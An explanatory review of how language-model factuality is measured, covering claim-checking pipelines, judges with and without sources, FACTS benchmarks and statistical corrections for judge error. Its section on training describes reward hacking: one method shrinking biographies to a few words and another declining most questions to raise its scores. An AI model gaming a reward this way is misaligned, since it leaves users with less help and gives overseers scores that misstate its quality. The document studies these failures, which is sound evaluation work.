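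Three people also did the judge's job by reading the search results for 50 claims, and all three gave the same verdict on 82% of them. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.73. Across 320 claims, people found that the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% unsettled. VeriScore merges the last two groups under the label "unsupported", so 15 out of every 16 "unsupported" claims in this sample were ones the search had not settled. For example, VeriScore itself marked as unsupported the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The claim may well be true, but no search result mentioned both.

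### What happens when someone repeats the measurement

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports an independent test of five methods for training models to be more factual. The original papers had used different models, questions, judges and scores, so nobody could compare their results. Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used VeriScore to score its long replies to 495 requests for biographies and 253 general factual requests from a set called Alpaca-Fact. For short answers, they used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all of TruthfulQA.

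They also varied the measurement while keeping the replies the same:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Scoring the same replies twice | The claim lists were identical for fewer than half of the replies |
| Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | The untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14% |
| Raising K from 5 to 29 for biographies | The untrained model's F1@K fell from 44% to 33% |
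| Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge for TruthfulQA | Up to a third of the labels changed, and the untrained model's accuracy rose from 42% to 47% |
| Leaving out replies that contain no claims, instead of scoring them zero | One trained model's precision on Alpaca-Fact rose from 10% to 78% |

Each pipeline choice examined (the evidence, K and the judge) changed the results more than any of the training methods did. Comparisons between models held under some of these changes. For example, the same two models did much worse than the rest on TruthfulQA with either judge. But changing the evidence altered the ranking on biographies, where two trained models went from scoring below the untrained one to scoring above it.

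Switching from the web to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. An earlier paper, *FactAlign* (2024), reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE, because the numbers of supported claims under the two sources had a correlation of 0.93, and the numbers of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. A high correlation doesn't rule out a large shift, since two sets of counts can rise and fall together while one is always lower. The two Wikipedia tests also differed in that Amatya and colleagues searched only the article about the person in question, so their judge had no access to facts that appear elsewhere in Wikipedia.

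### Which way do the errors point?

Two members of the team then checked 300 claims by hand, about half of which VeriScore had accepted. They saw the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the 261 claims that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.50. VeriScore's verdicts matched one person's labels on 80% of claims and the other's on 75%, about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

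On the claims where the two people agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These figures imply roughly the following counts:

| | People: supported | People: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepts | 118 | 4 | 122 |
| VeriScore rejects | 28 | 53 | 81 |
| Total | 146 | 57 | 203 |

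Wrong rejections outnumbered wrong acceptances by about seven to one, which would make VeriScore's precision estimates too low. The untrained model's measured precision on biographies was 35%. If 97% of its accepted claims and 35% of its rejected ones were actually supported, its true precision would be about 57%. This estimate is rough because the calculation leaves out claims on which the two people disagreed, which were probably harder, and the sample mixed replies from six models to two kinds of request.

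The gap between the score and the truth may be even wider. The labellers used only the search results they were given, and they counted a claim as unsupported if those results didn't settle it. So if the search missed the evidence for a true claim, the audit treated VeriScore's rejection as correct. Conversely, if a web page repeated a false claim, VeriScore and the labellers would both accept it.

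Other evidence suggests that these pipelines are too lenient. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran them on replies whose claims were already labelled. On the human-labelled FaStFact-Bench, FActScore accepted 47% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%. On a second set of replies, the three accepted 55% to 64%. But in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore accepted only about 4 of 57 unsupported claims (7%).

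Part of the difference probably comes from the labels. The people in the audit judged the same passages as VeriScore, so they tested only its final verdicts. The labels used by Zheng and colleagues did not depend on what each pipeline found, so a poor search could also cause an error. The replies also differed, and the audit excluded disputed claims. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator can't assume that a claim-by-claim score is too low or too high without checking a sample of verdicts from the same judge on the same kind of reply.

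Zheng and colleagues also built a verifier, EAVer, which groups claims about the same subject and searches only when its confidence is low. It used about 3 searches per reply, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. It still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench, though the older pipelines accepted more.

A score can also be too high even when every verdict is right, because the pipeline counts true claims that do not answer the request. Amatya and colleagues call these filler claims and had another language model identify them. Excluding them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the models that wrote at length. The real effect is probably smaller, since the two people who checked the removals agreed with only 55% of them. Repetition also inflates the score. In one biography, VeriScore counted "was a community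 leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims.

### Training a model to score well

These weaknesses matter more when developers use a factuality score to train a model. In one common approach, the model writes several replies to the same request, a program scores each one, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score gives credit for something other than accuracy, the model can learn to produce that instead, which researchers call reward hacking.

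Amatya and colleagues repeated the original experiments for the five training methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. On the common tests, none of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. Several apparent gains had little to do with greater factual knowledge.

A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37%, compared with 35% for the untrained model. But its average biography had shrunk from 274 words to 3 and contained only 0.4 supported claims. Most of the shortening came from an early stage of training on short answers to quiz-like questions. The problem was visible in FAITH's F1@K score, which was close to zero.

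KnowRL raised its accuracy score by declining to answer more questions. Its developers reported that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.9% to 4.6%, counting only the questions the model attempted. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and found a similar rise, from 2.0% to 5.7%. However, the model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's reward was two points for a correct answer, one for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. With these rewards, declining scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds.

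A third method, FactGRPO, bases most of its reward on S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. This resembles precision but favours longer replies. Four supported claims out of five earn 0.67, while 40 out of 50 earn 0.78. The reward also counts any supported claim, whatever its subject. When Amatya and colleagues asked their trained model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do, and earned 0.93 for factuality. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67. These replies came from a run without the part of the reward meant for relevance, but that part can add at most 0.1, and a second run that included it behaved much the same.

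FactGRPO's reward also depends on format. When Amatya and colleagues used this reward to score every model's replies, FactGRPO's replies scored higher only because the others failed a formatting check.

It is less clear that training made the models write more filler. On biographies, the relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims per reply from FactGRPO and 1.4 from the untrained model. The reward clearly gives credit for irrelevant facts, but the model did not produce noticeably more of them in this experiment. The training run was only about a tenth as long as the original, so a longer one might have had a different result. The short run also makes the small rise in precision that Amatya and colleagues measured, from 35.8% to 36.9%, weak evidence against the published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

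FactAlign's gain looks more genuine. Amatya and colleagues used SAFE to compare the released FactAlign model with the model it was built from. The number of claims per reply barely changed, while unsupported claims fell by 19% and supported ones rose by 6%. They failed to train such a model themselves, but they started from a smaller model and left out some of the original training data. They also trained each method once on a small model for the common tests, and FactAlign brought no significant improvement there.

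### How developers report factual errors in conversations

AI companies publish factuality results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

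Checking for a flagged error is easier because the grader has a specific error to look for, much as a reference answer would give it something specific to check against. Finding any error in a reply requires something closer to the full claim-by-claim procedure. The card's section on hallucinations does not name the grader or report how often its verdicts match human verdicts.

The choice of conversations also affects the results. OpenAI warns that it expects error rates on these examples to be much higher than in ordinary use. Comparisons may also make a new model look better than it should, since each example was included because an earlier model failed on it. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains few of the plausible mistakes that are hardest to spot.

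OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed this to 2% within hours and later changed it back. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test and omitted even the number of items.

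When errors are this rare, a grader's false alarms can greatly inflate the measured rate. Suppose that 2% of replies contain an error and the grader catches all of them, but also flags 2.2% of the replies that have none. The measured rate would be about 4.2%, more than twice the true one, even though the grader could agree with people on nearly 98% of replies.

An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per reply. The news site Aigazine reported that OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, with an AI grader that could search the web. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The rate per reply rises as replies get longer, even if the model is equally reliable on every claim. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a reply with 20 claims has an 18% chance of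 at least one error.

Anthropic has published several factuality results based on fixed sets of questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes a multilingual test in which the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. In another test, the model rejected false assumptions in users' questions 80% of the time. Such tests are easier to grade than open conversations, but they don't show how often a model includes a false claim in a long, mostly accurate reply.

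## What does a judge need to see?

A judge of short answers usually has a reference answer, and a claim-checking pipeline has search results, but many general-purpose judges have only the user's request and the model's answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much worse a judge performs when it cannot see the material an answer should agree with.

One example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people marked every error. A user asked what a second-floor extension to a house costs on average. The system looked up three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge checked this reply three times without seeing the passages and found nothing wrong. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and the same judge flagged the error when it also received the passages.

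A better judge would not have solved this problem without seeing the passages. The same reply would have been right if the passages had contained nothing about cost. A judge without the passages reads identical text in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts, and either verdict would be wrong in one of them.

The judge's own knowledge can make up for some of the missing information. A judge with a rough knowledge of building costs could reject a reply that put the price at $2 per square foot, but it couldn't use that knowledge to work out what three particular passages contained.

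A judge's own beliefs can also lead it to make mistakes. On question-and-answer pairs from the HaluEval dataset, a judge rejected 20% of the correct answers when it was given only the answers, 54% when it was also given the questions, and 15% when the supporting text was added. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer, which it then used as a reference. The prompts with and without the question also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

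### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues ran three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) with and without the source. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, which people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, counting a claim as right if the document supports it. Guessing scores 0.5.

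The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, not much better than guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the judges' scores without the documents differed by at most 0.022.

A judge this close to guessing gives good and bad models nearly the same score. Without the documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 43% of the supported claims, and its balanced accuracy of 0.575 implies that it accepted about 42% of the unsupported ones. With the documents, it rejected 15% of the supported claims and accepted about 26% of the unsupported ones. The table shows the raw scores these rates would produce for two hypothetical models.

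| Share of the model's claims that are supported | Raw score without the documents | Raw score with the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% | 79% |

The judge without the documents gets the weaker model's score right only by luck, because it gives the much better model nearly the same score.

On RAGTruth, the judges had to flag the faulty text in 300 answers, 50 of which contained no errors. The F1 score here combines the share of flagged text that people had also marked with the share of the text people had marked that the judge flagged.

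| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus, the strongest judge, scored lower without the source than Gemini did with it (0.217 against 0.336). Opus still scored lower in a rerun that asked for exact quotations and also showed Opus the user's question (0.343 against 0.553).

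The judges without the source flagged about 70% to 75% of the faulty text, but they also flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers, so they would have caught much of the faulty text by chance. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests judges on deliberately incomplete records, counts a finding only if the judge gives the right reason, since a judge can easily flag an error for the wrong reason.

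Seeing the source helped on all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. On HaluEval, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. In translations from English, seeing the original sentence made a judge miss more errors.

The judge also needs the right source. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a document from another RAGTruth example raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the true source lowered them to 7.5. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the true source did much less harm, reducing the share of errors found by only about five percentage points. The judge didn't need the whole source either. Given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source, with slightly more false alarms.

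A judge that lacks the relevant material can also make answers worse if a system revises them on its advice. In one experiment, two models wrote replies that had to meet requirements such as a set length or format, and a program checked the results. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the figure fell to 70%. It rose from 84% to 87% when the models were simply told to revise, and to 88% when they used reports from a judge that had seen the instructions.

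Several things limit how far these results can be trusted. Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, an evaluation company. They wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Fifty went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the threshold they had set. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from cybernetics (the theory of control systems) failed. They also kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them.

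Some of the results depend on how a program matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors, and no person checked the matches. On a larger RAGTruth sample, the program used a lenient matching rule and counted 65% of the errors as found when the judge didn't have the source and 91% when it did. With a strict rule, the figures were 95% and 92%, so the advantage of having the source disappeared. The LLM-AggreFact scores and the F1 scores in the table do not depend on this matching, so they are better evidence that the source helps the judge.

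### Judging questions that the judge cannot answer

Many questions come without a source document, so a judge has to work out the answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges grade when they can't. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

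One question concerns a two-year telephone lease that costs $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the first nine months is $7,875. A judge that confuses this expense with the $3,000 already paid would reject the correct answer and accept $3,000.

Five of the six models also served as judges, so Krumdick and colleagues could compare each judge's grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on the rest. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels when the judge graded one answer at a time.

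| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
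| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions the judges had themselves answered incorrectly, their verdicts without a reference agreed with people only slightly more than chance. Using their own answers as references did little to help. With a human-written reference, every judge's agreement with people rose to a kappa of at least 0.56. Qwen, a small model, agreed with people more closely when given a reference than GPT-4o did without one.

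Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers being graded, which probably differs between the questions a judge answered correctly and those it got wrong. This may be why GPT-4o's kappa with a human reference is higher on the questions it got wrong. The effect of the reference is safer to compare, because the judge grades the same answers each time.

The judges are old, and newer models can probably answer many of these questions. But evaluators need hard questions to tell the best models apart, and a judge of similar ability is most likely to get those wrong.

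### When a reference helps and when it misleads

A reference has to be correct to be useful. Krumdick and colleagues also tested other kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a human-written reference that people had edited to make it wrong. With GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed as correct, kappa was 0.61, so checking a model's answers may be nearly as good as writing references from scratch. But the checking is necessary, because 15 of the original references that GPT-4 wrote for the 40 MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

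A judge does not always follow the reference it receives. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge sometimes recognised a wrong reference and correctly overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deliberately swapped reference answers and found that judges often failed to apply a reference that conflicted with their own knowledge. This tendency can lead to a correct verdict when the reference is out of date, but it causes an error when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken.

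Even a correct reference can make grading worse if many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 632 sentences from summaries of news articles, about half of which contained an error. Each article also had a correct summary written by a person, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the sentences in four conditions:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
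|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Both | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the reference summary as well as the article undid most of the improvement from the article, probably because two good summaries can select different facts. If an article reports that a flood killed three people and closed a bridge, the reference summary might mention only the deaths. A judge that relies on the reference would then flag a true sentence about the bridge. Kumar and colleagues think judges favour the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this explanation. The result held in three runs, though all used the same judge and articles.

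On HaluEval questions with a single correct answer, the judge did best with the reference answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question, 0.852 with the supporting text, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the text. The financial questions in *No Free Labels* were also written to have unambiguous answers, so the two studies are consistent. A reference answer is good evidence when it is the only acceptable answer, but to judge a summary, the judge needs the article.

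### How the FACTS benchmarks grade answers

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, gives the judge the full document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe 1,719 tasks in which a model has to answer a request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The grading works as follows:

1. The judge reads the document, the request and the model's response.
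2. It accepts the response only if the supplied material supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim is enough for a rejection.
3. A separate check asks whether the response deals with the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3" fails this check, even if the document supports it.
4. The final score counts only responses that pass both checks, averaged over more than one judge.

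The test became one part of a larger set in December 2025, when Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, also replaced its judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They compared the new judges with human labels on 320 responses. The published figures imply that people found 252 of these fully supported and 68 not, and that the judges performed as follows:

| Judge | Supported responses accepted | Unsupported responses accepted | Agreement with people | Kappa |
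|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 51% | 76% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 32% | 72% | 0.32 |
| A judge that accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0 |

Seeing the document is evidently not enough to make a judge reliable. Gemini accepted about half of the responses that contained an unsupported claim, and both judges agreed with people less often than a judge that accepts everything would have. They still did better than the three original judges on the same 320 responses. The new judges' macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for accepted and rejected responses, was about 65, compared with between 53 and 60 for the old judges with their original instructions.

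If the error rates in the table held for every model, a model whose responses were fully supported 90% of the time would score about 74% before the check on whether they addressed the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published grounding score, also 74%. This doesn't show that 90% of its responses were fully supported, because the published score includes the second check and the judges' error rates may differ between models.

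The larger set has three other parts. Two of them, which test memory and web search, compare short answers with reference answers. The third, FACTS Multimodal, asks questions about images, and its judge uses a list of facts that people wrote for each question. A response must include the essential facts without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. One model described a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet and included all four essential facts, but failed because it said the artist's name was in white text when the text was black.

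Cheng and colleagues checked both parts of this grading against human labels. The judge's estimates of the share of essential facts that a response covered had a rank correlation of 0.64 with people's estimates. When they turned these shares into pass-or-fail verdicts, the macro F1 was 72.3, and for contradictions it was 78.2.

The judge was fairly strict, which these averages don't show. It passed only 64% of the responses that people thought covered the essential facts, and 82% of those in which people found no contradiction. If the two kinds of error are independent, a response that deserves to pass both checks would do so about 53% of the time. The top score on this part was 47%, so the low scores may partly reflect the judge's errors.

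Google DeepMind (2025) reported that no model reached 70% on the average of the four parts. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%.

### What a faithfulness score leaves open

FACTS Grounding measures faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues specify that a model must not use outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. Given the leaflet with the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower, a model should therefore pass if it repeats that year and fail if it gives the correct one.

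A model can also be good at following documents and poor at recalling facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest grounding score, 69.9%, but scored 30.7% on questions answered from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% on the memory questions.

To estimate factual accuracy from faithfulness, an evaluator also has to know how reliable the documents are. Suppose the documents support 95% of a model's claims and 90% of those supported claims are true. The supported claims then contribute 85.5 percentage points to the model's accuracy. The other 5% could all be false or all be true, so the model's accuracy is between 85.5% and 90.5%. Even a perfect judge of faithfulness could not narrow that range, because doing so requires checking the unsupported claims against evidence outside the documents.

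## How do human labels correct a judge's score?

A judge can make mistakes even when it has the right evidence. The graders of FACTS Grounding, for example, accepted a third to a half of the unsupported responses. If people label a sample of the answers, an evaluator can measure the judge's mistakes and estimate what the score would have been without them. The two main methods are the Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference, and they can give different results from the same labels.

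### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let q1 stand for the judge's sensitivity and q0 for its specificity. Collecting the terms that contain the accuracy in the raw-score formula gives

raw score = (q0 + q1 − 1) × accuracy + (1 − q0)

The last term, 1 − q0, is the raw score of a model that gets everything wrong. It is 30% for the judge in the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each extra point of accuracy adds q0 + q1 − 1 = 0.6 points to the raw score. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. It is the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts both at the same rate.

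Solving the equation for the accuracy gives the correction:

accuracy = (raw score + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, the raw score was 60%, so the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, which is the true accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

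The table shows the average raw score that this judge would give to models of different accuracy.

| True accuracy | Average raw score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | +26 |
| 30% | 48% | +18 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones, because a weak model gives many wrong answers that the judge can mistakenly accept, and a strong model gives many right answers that it can mistakenly reject. If a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the mistakes cancel out at 75% accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects 75 of the 750 right ones and accepts 75 of the 250 wrong ones. For any judge, the mistakes cancel out at an accuracy of (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), where q0 is the share of wrong answers it rejects and q1 is the share of right answers it accepts.

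Raw scores also make differences between models look smaller. A model whose true accuracy improves from 50% to 90% appears to improve only from 60% to 84%. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the raw scores still rank the models correctly on average, and the correction widens the gaps between them without changing their order.

The formula can give impossible results. It would correct a raw score of 25% from this judge to −8%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero. A result far below zero suggests that the error rates are wrong, because on average this judge should accept at least 30% of any model's answers.

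The same method works when the judge has more than two grades, such as SimpleQA's correct, incorrect and not attempted. The evaluator then needs to know, for answers that deserve a given grade, how often the judge gives them each of the possible grades. Two grades require two rates, three require six, and six require thirty, so the number of human labels needed grows quickly. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that used six grades and favoured the middle ones. It gave "weak accept" to 312 of 1,000 items on average, when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265.

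### How precise is the corrected score?

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set, and chance errors in these estimates carry over to the corrected score. Suppose the judge grades n answers, and a separate calibration set contains m1 right answers and m0 wrong ones. The variance of the corrected score, which measures how much it would differ from one repetition of the test to the next, is approximately

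variance = [raw score × (1 − raw score) / n + (1 − accuracy)² × q0 × (1 − q0) / m0 + accuracy² × q1 × (1 − q1) / m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The values below are for the example, with 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

- The first term, 0.00024, comes from the choice of test answers. A different 1,000 would have had a slightly different raw score.
- The second, 0.00053, comes from the estimate of specificity. Its weight is the square of the share of wrong answers, because specificity matters only for those.
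- The third, 0.00023, comes from the estimate of sensitivity and has a corresponding weight for right answers.
- The denominator, 0.6² = 0.36, reflects the stretching. The correction divides by 0.6, so it makes every chance error 1.67 times as large.

The three terms add up to 0.00099, and dividing by 0.36 gives 0.00275. The square root of this is the standard error, 5.2 percentage points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±10.3 points. If the test were repeated many times, a range calculated this way around the corrected score would contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

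Grading more answers with the judge reduces only the first term. Even with an unlimited number of graded answers, the margin would be ±8.9 points, and only more human labels could reduce it further. A judge with a J of 0.2 would multiply every chance error by five.

These formulas are unreliable for small calibration sets. If a judge accepted all 20 right answers in a calibration set, its estimated sensitivity would be 100% and the third term would disappear, even though the judge might still reject some right answers. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two calibration counts, make a similar adjustment to the raw score, and slightly shift the centre of the interval. For the example with 1,000 test answers, their interval runs from 39% to 60%.

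### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. They used it, for instance, to estimate what share of galaxies have spiral arms, from a small number of human labels and a computer's classifications of over a million images. With a judge, it works as follows:

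1. The judge grades every answer.
2. People label a random sample of the answers.
3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's score on that sample from the human score on it.
4. The evaluator adds the difference to the judge's score on all the answers.

Suppose people label 200 answers and find 92 of them right, or 46%. The judge accepts 114 of the same 200, or 57%, so its score on the sample is 11 points too high. If its raw score on all the answers is 60%, subtracting those 11 points gives an estimate of 49%. The evaluator doesn't have to calculate sensitivity or specificity, and the method also works for scores that are not simply right or wrong.

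A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels would be without it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, w:

estimate = human score on the sample + w × (raw score on all answers − raw score on the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the judge accepted 57% of the sample but 60% of all the answers, so the sample probably contains a slightly lower share of right answers than the full set. The weight determines how much to adjust the estimate for this difference.

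When the judge has graded far more answers than people have labelled, the best weight is the probability that an accepted answer is right minus the probability that a rejected one is right. For this judge the probabilities are 75% and 12.5%, so the best weight is 0.625 and the estimate is 46% + 0.625 × 3% = 47.9%. In practice, the evaluator estimates the weight from the labelled sample.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction fits the same equation with a weight of 1 / J, which is 1.67 for this judge. The table compares the methods when there are 200 human labels, half of them on right answers, and an unlimited number of judged answers.

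| Method | Weight on the judge | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±6.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.625 | ±5.5 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±6.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.67 | ±8.9 |

Adjusting for the judge's verdicts helps because a sample that happens to contain few right answers will usually also have a low raw score. But the raw score also varies for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, the judge may accept more of the wrong answers than usual. A larger weight magnifies this noise. With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction magnifies it so much that the 200 human labels alone would give a more precise estimate.

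Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the original prediction-powered method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that when verdicts are simply right or wrong, no standard method can be more precise than the tuned version without further assumptions. Both proofs assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored.

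### When the labelled answers have a different mix

Evaluators often cannot meet that condition. They may want to reuse labels from an older model that made more mistakes, or they may have collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers to study the judge's errors.

Suppose the true accuracy on the test is 50%, but 75% of the labelled answers are right. The judge then accepts about 75% of the labelled answers and 60% of the test answers. On average, the methods give these estimates:

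| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 75% | 75% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 75% − 0.6 × 15 | 66% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 75% − 1 × 15 | 60% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 75% − 1.67 × 15 | 50% |

The tuned weight is 0.6 rather than 0.625 because it depends on the mix of labelled answers. The two sets differ in true accuracy by 25 points, but their judge scores differ by only 15. Only the Rogan–Gladen weight restores the full 25 points. The other methods attribute part of the real difference to sampling error.

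The Rogan–Gladen correction is more robust but less precise. It uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and leaves out the share of right answers in the calibration set. That share is valuable information about accuracy when the calibration set is a random sample of the answers being scored, but using it biases the estimate if the mix of right and wrong answers has changed.

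Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where test accuracy was 50% and the share of right answers in the calibration sets ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed close to 50% on average, while the other estimates moved further from 50% as the calibration set's share of right answers did.

Prediction-powered inference can be adapted to this kind of change. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used an adapted version to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013, although the proportion of plankton to other material had changed. According to Fiedler, adapting the tuned method to reuse labels across models turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it loses its advantage in precision.

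### The assumption that error rates stay the same

The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the share of right answers differs between the calibration set and the test set, but only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Using the same judge and prompt does not guarantee this.

For example, suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers, whatever their length, but 20% of wrong short answers and 40% of wrong long ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of wrong short and wrong long answers would put the acceptance rate for wrong answers at 30%. If a new model writes only long answers and half are right, its raw score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%. Correcting that score with the rates from the calibration set gives 58%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

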